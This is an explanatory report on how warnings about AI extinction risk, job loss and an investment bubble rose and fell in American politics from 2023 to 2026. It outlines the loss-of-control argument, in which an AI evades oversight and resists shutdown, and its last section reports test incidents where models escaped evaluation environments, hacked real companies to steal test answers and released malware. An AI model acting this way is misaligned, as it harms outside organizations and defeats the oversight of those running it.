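# The return of AI existential risk to American politics, and its competition with fears about jobs and a financial bubble

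## Three warnings about AI and how political attention is measured

Three warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have recurred in American politics since 2023. The first is that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which is known as existential risk. The second is that AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The third is that investors have overvalued AI and that a collapse in investment will hurt the wider economy. Politicians' interest in existential risk has risen, fallen and risen again over that time, although the warning has changed little.

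The warning that AI could cause human extinction reached a wide public on May 30, 2023, with the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The center had collected signatures for its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the frontier labs, as the companies that train the most capable models are often called. Geoffrey Hinton also signed. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both won Nobel Prizes the following year.

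By 2025 governments had largely stopped focusing on AI safety. According to Lawfare, international summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 had concentrated on safety, but the 2025 summit in Paris dealt mostly with economic opportunity. In Washington, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), the White House's wish for the frontier labs to succeed "largely drowned out" talk of regulating them.

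On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies "are gambling with our lives", as Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. His post drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and politicians of both parties repeated the warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, found at least four similar warnings since 2023, several of them from far more senior people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views.

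So the wording of the warning cannot explain how it was received. AI had changed in the meantime, and so had the public's view of the industry. To work out which change mattered, it helps to know the claims in each warning and what would count as success.

### What each warning asserts

The best-known argument for existential risk ends with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It has roughly five steps:

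1. AI becomes good enough at research to speed up the development of better AI, which speeds it up again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.
2. The loop, or ordinary progress without it, produces superintelligence.
3. Developers have not by then solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend.
4. A system with other goals evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down.
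5. People die, or lose control for good.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean any scenario in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This includes AI systems actively undermining controls and people passively giving control away. The passive form need not be sudden. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) discusses a scenario in which AI gradually displaces people from work, culture and administration until institutions no longer serve them. Jedlička doubts the process would be so smooth, because the scenario assumes that societies slide toward catastrophe without organized resistance.

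Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe. A government or a small group could use capable AI to design a biological weapon or to attack power grids and other infrastructure. This requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with its own goals, so someone who finds the five steps far-fetched can still worry about misuse.

A critic of the five steps has to refute only one of them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second attempt. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break such arguments, drawn from hundreds of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, into premises. It then looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement. On existential risk, about 40% of these concerned cause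 and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. One interviewer chose all the guests, so the figures describe expert argument better than public opinion, but they suggest that the participants disagree about whether extinction will happen and that few are indifferent to it.

The potential victims are everyone alive and all later generations. Coxon gave the end of the decade as the timeframe. Present systems cannot cause a loss of control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report as summarized in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* noted that the periods for which AI agents can work alone "are lengthening rapidly". The proposed policies include a ban on superintelligence, a treaty to slow development and a legally required means of shutting systems down, all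 drastic by the standards of technology regulation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify closing the whole field.

In the job-loss narrative, AI learns to do the tasks that make up an occupation, employers find it cheaper than people, and they lay workers off or stop hiring. New work does not appear fast enough to absorb those workers. Most of the dispute is about whether enough new work will appear in time. Among the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied, nearly half of the root disagreements about employment were over forecasts, because optimists expected AI to create occupations as earlier machines had and pessimists expected the pattern to break. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both thought that AI would eliminate jobs, but they disagreed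 about whether the losses would correct themselves without government help.

People in knowledge-based professions are the most exposed, especially new entrants. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarized early evidence that demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is falling, although total employment may not be. The harm would come within months or a few years, and voters can check the prediction against their own workplaces. The usual proposed remedies are retraining, more generous unemployment insurance and taxes on automation, all of which a legislator can support without having an opinion on superintelligence.

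In the bubble narrative, investors expect enormous profits from AI, so they bid up share prices and lend companies the money to build data centers. Revenue then disappoints or comes too late, prices fall, lenders take losses and construction stops. Anthropic's planned sale of shares could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but a high valuation doesn't prove there is a bubble. Whether it is too high depends on future profits. A crash would hurt shareholders (including anyone whose pension fund holds technology stocks), lenders, construction workers and, if credit tightened, businesses with no connection to AI. People who predict a crash can be right that prices will fall but wrong for years about when. Their remedies belong to financial regulation: disclosure of debts, limits on bank lending to the sector, and a refusal to rescue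 failed companies.

### What a 10% p(doom) means

People in the field often express their view of existential risk as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for making this estimate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

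Researchers with quite different beliefs could share Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, taken here as exactly 10%. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only through superintelligence. One researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone within those ten years, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Another is certain that superintelligence is coming and thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which also gives 10%. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, the first researcher's estimate would rise to 20%, while the second's would stay at 10%.

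The estimate is a 10% probability, not a prediction that a tenth of humanity will die, and the remaining 90% may include other bad outcomes. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, Common Dreams reported, and located the danger in superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

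Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction and sets no deadline. In response to one question in a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher estimates, and a politician can accurately quote either figure.

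Axios observed that people in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside the labs hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a 10% risk is intolerable in aviation even if the estimate is imprecise. But aviation has regulators who decide how much risk is acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to validate the level of risk that an AI developer chooses to accept before releasing a model.

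### Attention, concern, salience and official action

Commentators often say that a warning has gained traction, which can mean any of four things. One is media attention, which is the easiest to count, in articles, broadcasts and views, and to overrate. Lichtenberg at one point writes of over 100 million "accounts" when the figure is for views. X can count several views from one person, and a view does not show that anyone read the post, let alone believed it.

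Concern is how worried people say they are when surveyed about a particular risk. A Pew Research Center poll published in August 2026, weeks before Coxon resigned, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The August edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) added that fear for jobs was the main reason among adults under 30. The rise can't be credited to the extinction warning.

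Salience is how much an issue matters to people or politicians compared with other issues. It can be low even when concern is high. In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 voters in a congressional district, 700 say they worry that AI could wipe out humanity. But when asked which issue matters most to their vote, 410 name prices, 220 immigration, 190 health care, 20 AI and 160 something else. An advocacy group will publish the 70% figure, but the district's representative will give AI the low priority that the 2% figure implies. An issue can also worry few people but be highly salient to them. If only 100 of the 1,000 voters object to a planned data center, but those 100 will vote on nothing else, the representative has good reason to listen to them.

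The choice of question also affects whether one fear appears to displace another. When a survey asks how worried people are about each issue, a respondent can be very worried about extinction, unemployment and a market crash at once, so concern about all three can rise together. If respondents may name only one most important issue, the share naming AI can rise only if the share giving another answer falls. A researcher who uses only that question will find competition between issues regardless of how worried people are about each one.

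Finally, official action means laws, orders, hearings and votes. A senator's remark on television requires little commitment and doesn't count, though it may show that a position has entered the Overton window, the range of views a politician can hold without seeming extreme.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in 1972, after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues those voters thought most important closely matched the ones their news sources covered most, but this didn't show whether the coverage influenced voters' priorities or reflected them. In a 1982 study, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested this by adding stories about chosen problems to a week of television newscasts. Viewers came to rate most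 of those problems as more important.

Framing an issue means presenting one aspect of it as what the issue is about. In a 1997 experiment by Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley, people who saw a news report that treated a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech were more willing to tolerate the rally than those whose report treated it as a threat to public order. A reporter can likewise describe a data center as a burden on household electricity bills, as a source of construction jobs or as the place where a company will train a superintelligence. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of articles and posts. It describes "framing contests", in which rival groups promote their preferred way of seeing AI, and identifies whether to slow down or speed up AI development as a central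 point of contention.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The public record of speeches, posts and news reports is best for establishing who said what, and whether a senator spoke before or after a particular event. It is weak evidence of why they said it. It also overrepresents people who were already prominent, because reporters seldom write about what a warning failed to change.

Surveys show what people answer at a given moment, and a change over time is trustworthy only if the pollster has kept the same wording. A sharp rise in concern between August and October 2026 could be due to Coxon's post, but also to anything else that happened in September. Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning people to read different messages, so that any difference between the groups, apart from chance, comes from the message. They usually don't show whether the effect lasts or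 whether it holds up in ordinary life, where people see several warnings in a week and can ignore them all.

Official acts are stronger evidence of political attention than words, especially when they take more effort or carry more political risk. Introducing a bill is weak evidence, because any member of Congress can do it and most bills never become law. Even when a bill passes, it may be unclear which fear motivated its supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centers, and a colleague might vote for the moratorium out of concern about electricity prices, jobs or human survival.

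Elections have the greatest consequences and are the hardest to interpret. Candidates differ on dozens of issues, so a critic of AI can win for reasons unrelated to AI. Connecting the win to AI requires other evidence, such as a poll of that candidate's voters or a comparison with similar districts.

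## The public debate from 2023 to the summer of 2026

Press attention fits the common three-stage account of the debate fairly well: extinction dominated in 2023, jobs and a financial bubble took over by 2025, and extinction came back in 2026. The account is a poor description of Congress, where a small group of members kept talking about loss of control after most journalists had dropped the subject. It also leaves out the opposition to data centers, the buildings that house AI computers. That opposition began with electricity bills and land use and had little to do with any of the three warnings.

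### Extinction leads, 2023 to early 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. He told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. ChatGPT was five months old, and Lichtenberg recalls that most people were still astonished by AI. Data centers were not yet a political issue, so Hinton could not draw on existing hostility to the industry.

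The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement at the end of that month. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed it, as Heaven reported in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. Meta's leaders did not sign, and Meta later helped lead the opposition in Washington.

Newspapers took up the warning at once. On June 8, 2023, a University of Nottingham blogger searched the news database Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000. Without a figure for earlier years, that count can't show whether coverage had increased, but a longer comparison in The Conversation suggests that it had. In 2023, for the first time, more newspaper articles containing the word "apocalypse" touched on AI than on nuclear concerns.

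Senators were interested too, though they did not always understand the warning as it was meant. When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called the effect on jobs his own "biggest nightmare". That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, including one on the workforce and one on "doomsday scenarios".

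By then reporters were asking who was paying for the warning. In October 2023 Politico described a fellowship program that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main funder had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI the greatest danger of the century. A critic of the movement, writing in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, named Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the since-convicted Sam Bankman-Fried as the movement's largest funders and complained that journalists seldom mentioned them. The reports allowed opponents to present the extinction warning as the project of a few billionaires, although the source of the money has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction, and Hinton did not need that money to be heard.

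### Industry and the White House push back, 2024 to summer 2025

Politico reported that by the spring of 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign in response, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told members of Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

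Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He told Politico that more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous, and that the possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots". Obernolte already opposed licensing the most capable models, so he was not a neutral observer. Lieu's comments are better evidence because he had signed the extinction statement. In 2023 he had called himself "freaked out" by the most capable systems. A year later he said that fear was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to prevent.

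It is unclear how much of this was the lobbyists' doing. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022, 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101, or 24% of all federal lobbyists, in 2024. The count includes lobbyists on every side of every AI issue. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's debate, argues instead that the people who issued the warnings went too far in 2023 and brought the backlash on themselves. The two explanations could both be true, because lobbyists would have found it easier to persuade a legislator who had heard confident predictions of catastrophe and then watched a year pass without one.

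The House task force finished its work in December 2024. All 24 members, half from each party, endorsed its 253-page report and 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS. The Federal Bar Association's list of the report's chapters includes one on education and the workforce and another on energy use and data centers, but none on extinction or loss of control. So Congress had put jobs and data centers on its agenda well before either became a popular cause.

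The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. According to The New York Review of Books, the investor Ben Horowitz said Donald Trump had written that passage himself. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Yet some members of Congress were becoming more worried. At a hearing in June 2025 before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Rep. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced and asked whether a government could lose control of its own system. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research. Rep. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected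 that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said such questions would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but conceded that Washington had seemed to wake up once before, in the spring of 2023. In June 2025 Congress was also weighing a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI.

Fears about job loss were growing too. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He was now the most prominent person warning about both job loss and existential risk.

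### GPT-5 and "the Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that Altman had boasted it felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. Many people expected a big step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do whatever humans can do. Instead, GPT-5 launched with a faulty router (the component that decides which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and a colder manner. OpenAI had also cut off its older models without warning, and had to restore one after users protested. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025) reported Altman's admission that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch.

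The launch was poor evidence that AI progress was slowing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, GPT-5 was not much larger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap, and OpenAI had created that expectation by naming the model GPT-5. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing trend. METR had also just found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed repairs before anyone could use it, so the trend may have overstated the agents' practical value. Transformer expected policymakers to miss this and to feel less urgency about preparing for more powerful systems.

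Two days after the release, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued, in the post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), that people worried about extinction had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, kept overtaking one another and were specializing in different things. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he added that models still could not set their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output.

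Sacks had fair evidence against one company suddenly pulling away from the rest. He had much less evidence that AI would stay under control, since five companies in close competition could each build a system that none of them could control. He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the situation could change. In the same post he called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He rejected the warnings of both extinction and job loss because he thought AI was less capable than the people issuing them believed. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, saying the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

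### Bubble talk in late 2025

Some investors had been predicting a crash for months. In January 2025 Dalio compared the market to that of 1998 or 1999, shortly before internet stocks collapsed. In July Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, suggested that the AI bubble was bigger than the internet one had been. socialscience.international's *The AI Bubble* collects these warnings, and its author had published one in May 2024. In August 2025 the executives whose companies stood to lose most began to agree. Altman told the same group of reporters to whom he admitted the failures of the GPT-5 launch that investors were overexcited about AI. He also predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs later made similar concessions.

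Google searches give a rough measure of how far the idea spread. American searches for "AI bubble" reached a peak on August 20, within a week of Altman's remark, and AllMind then reported that the fear appeared to have faded. But *U.S. Google searches for AI bubble skyrockets 950%* found a higher peak in the week ending November 1. On Google Trends' scale, where the busiest week is 100, interest rose from 8 to 84 in the year to mid-November. The District of Columbia had the highest search rate in the country. On X, posts about the bubble by prominent accounts nearly tripled between September and October, according to GlobalData's *Influencer discussions on AI bubble surge 200% on X*. Like views of a post, these figures measure attention, which may not reflect concern.

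Financial analysts were less alarmed than the search figures might suggest. Lichtenberg reported in *Deutsche Bank on ‘the summer AI turned ugly’* (2025) that the bank's analysts thought markets "more sober" than in the internet bubble but worried about the numbers behind data center spending. Kahn reported in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?* (2025) that by the end of October talk of a bubble was common among investors but much less so among senior executives. That week Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

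That autumn was discouraging for people worried about extinction. Obsolete wrote that talk of a bubble had "overwhelmed the discourse", and published excerpts from interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." None of the best-known interviewees had given up the underlying argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it had never depended on AGI being close, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even a 30-year wait would justify far more work on the problem.

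In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller which argues that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. On October 22 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The signatories were more politically varied than the scientists and executives who had warned about AI in 2023.

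October 2025 fits the three-stage account least well. Bubble searches peaked the week after the statement on superintelligence. Earlier that month, Sanders had released a Senate report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, as Chueri and Törnberg note in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). All three warnings circulated at once, and the bubble got the most attention.

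In November Mikie Sherrill and Abigail Spanberger won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia after criticizing data centers in their campaigns. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a winning message and quoted an activist who explained that voters "don't like subsidizing rich people".

### Coding agents and job-loss essays, early 2026

Within weeks of the new year, few people in the industry were talking about a slowdown. In the New York Magazine article *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse*, Herrman (2026) attributed the change to updates that had suddenly made several models much better at writing software. Enthusiasm centered on Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs programs on a user's instructions.

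Amodei used the attention to publish a 20,000-word essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", on January 26. He warned that AI would "test who we are as a species" and that political systems might not be mature enough for the power it would bring. Fortune (2026) noted the next day that he had worried about catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted biological weapons, for years. The essay drew so much attention largely because his company had just produced the most admired AI tool of the season. Herrman told readers to keep in mind that investors reportedly valued the company at about $350 billion, and he found the essay's political proposals timid compared with its predictions. Sacks had declared the doomers wrong in August. By late January, according to Fortune (2026), he was warning that pessimism about AI could cause America to lose its lead over China.

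In February warnings about job losses reached a far larger audience. Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, published an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", that drew tens of millions of views on X. He told readers that AI had already taken over the technical part of his job and would soon do the same to theirs, and he compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic. Later that month the investment newsletter Citrini Research published a scenario of a crisis in 2028 in which AI does everything its makers promised, office workers lose their jobs and cut their spending, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by more than a third.

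Local newspapers found their own examples. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) discussed a Cleveland editor who had argued that technology was making journalism degrees worthless. The columnist called it a crisis "thrust in the face of all Americans".

Shares in software companies fell by about 20% in the same period. Heavy selling had begun before Shumer's essay appeared, at the start of February, when Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. People who warned of a bubble in the autumn had predicted a crash caused by AI falling short of expectations, but investors sold software shares in February because they thought AI might work well enough to replace those companies' products.

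An extinction warning issued in the same week as Shumer's essay received much less notice. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, writing that "the world is in peril". The post had about 1 million views after 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. The comparison is suggestive, but Shumer told readers what would happen to them and roughly when, while Sharma wrote about several crises, of which AI was only one, and gave no probability or date.

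On February 25 Sanders told the Senate that the country was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026). A month later a Canadian research center released an interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its premise was that people had begun using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and had moved on from fears that it would end the world.

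### Data centers and Claude Mythos, spring and summer 2026

Opposition to data centers had been growing since 2024 with little connection to the arguments about AI itself. An early report by the research firm Data Center Watch, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found 142 activist groups in 24 states. They usually complained about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that the cost of new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer" but to the utility's customers.

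Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period, with groups in 49 states. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year, including proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium.

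The $130 billion figure is an imperfect measure of opposition because it combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, many of which developers may still build. In the earlier report, delays accounted for $46 billion of the $64 billion. The figure also rises when the average project gets larger, even if opposition does not grow. The number of groups is better evidence of growing opposition, though a firm that sells reports on opposition has reason to look for it thoroughly.

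Three polling organizations found that public opinion turned against data centers in February and March, Lichtenberg reports. The job-loss essays appeared in the same months, and some of the people who objected to a local data center may have been objecting to AI. Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made the connection explicit by introducing a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers. Over the summer, two governors who had welcomed the industry, Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict construction. Both had staked some of their economic record on attracting the industry, so reversing course was politically riskier than giving a speech about extinction.

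Meanwhile a new model had given members of Congress something more specific to fear, though the danger was misuse rather than loss of control. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic therefore restricted it to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

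At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI on April 16, members of both parties expressed worry about Mythos, according to an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the witnesses whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone but that the government should pay for serious safety research.

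Members also raised federal workers' use of chatbots, AI-generated pornography, the war with Iran and the energy AI consumes. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" once people in his district began to feel the effects. Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, likened one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

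In June Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause in AI development, in response to the possibility of AI that improves itself. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* judged the proposal radical by the industry's standards but too weak for the danger it described. That month Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

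### Whether the warnings took turns

Extinction received a small share of news coverage of AI risk even when it was the warning people talked about most. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage from six regions by the kinds of risk mentioned, and an article could count under several. European and Middle Eastern outlets gave existential risks the most emphasis, at 9%. In another region the figure was 6.7%, compared with 50.9% for societal risks. *10 Graphs about Sentiments in AI News Coverage* found that reporting on AI safety and risk most often covered ethical issues, job displacement and misuse. Fewer stories covered advanced AI, but they made up the largest share of those that expressed fear, which may be why people remember 2023 for its warnings of extinction. Much other coverage contained no warning. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical,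 helps build up the AI hype* summarizes research that found reporting on AI to be mostly positive and led by the industry.

Legislators were slow to discuss AI's effect on jobs, despite the attention the subject received elsewhere. Chueri and Törnberg used language models to classify about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches on AI and work became more common but still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were for investment and wider adoption, 21.8% for regulation or restriction, and only 2.3% for compensating workers. These international figures are only a rough guide to Washington, but they suggest that a legislator who brings up AI and work is more likely to want faster adoption than to warn of harm.

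There have been two attempts to count views within Congress, both subjective. *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted in January 2026, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. It counted about 20 members who took AGI seriously and found no substantial statement about AI of any kind from 151. Of the 21 members it names, seven worried mainly or only about losing a race with China. Those who worried about humanity as a whole were mostly Democrats, but they included Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. They also included Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and asked for evidence of harm in 2024.

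In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their general attitude to AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical, a sharp change from the bipartisanship of the 2024 task force. When Mathur asked members to check their classification, so many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical" that she moved about a dozen of them to "mixed". Many Democrats evidently wanted to restrain AI companies without seeming to oppose AI.

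The three-stage account is most accurate as a description of which warning was loudest: extinction in the spring of 2023, a financial bubble in the autumn of 2025 and job loss in February 2026. Warnings about job loss were never really absent, since Blumenthal was already voicing them in May 2023. Warnings about extinction lost press attention in 2024 and 2025, but they had won over more House members by June 2025, two months before Sacks declared the extinction narrative dead. Fears of a bubble persisted after belief in rapid progress revived. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that fund managers surveyed by Bank of America still ranked an AI share bubble as the greatest extreme risk to markets, and that Google's spending on AI had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time.

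## The incidents of July 2026 and the resignation that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. The disclosures gave real examples to people who warned about loss of control and had previously argued mostly from forecasts, although both companies said the models had been pursuing tasks people had given them.

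### Break-ins during testing

On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, identified the models as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and they broke in to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named a second victim, Modal Labs.

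Altman called it "a significant security incident" in a statement, Fatimah (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Some researchers thought "rogue" was too human a word for software working toward a goal that people had set. But OpenAI had not intended the models to cheat, and it was slow to notice that they had. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. By July 29 OpenAI had not said whether it agreed.

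Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered an outside organization's real systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents affected three organizations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the test environment. In the worst case, a model gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

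Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models mostly believed that their targets were fictional. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that description, and it fits Claude Opus 4.7 badly. That model, the oldest of the three involved, recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and decided that it was not, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It then released malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was available. Anthropic conceded that the lengths to which the model went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed about its surroundings. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic took some encouragement from this, but acknowledged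 that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

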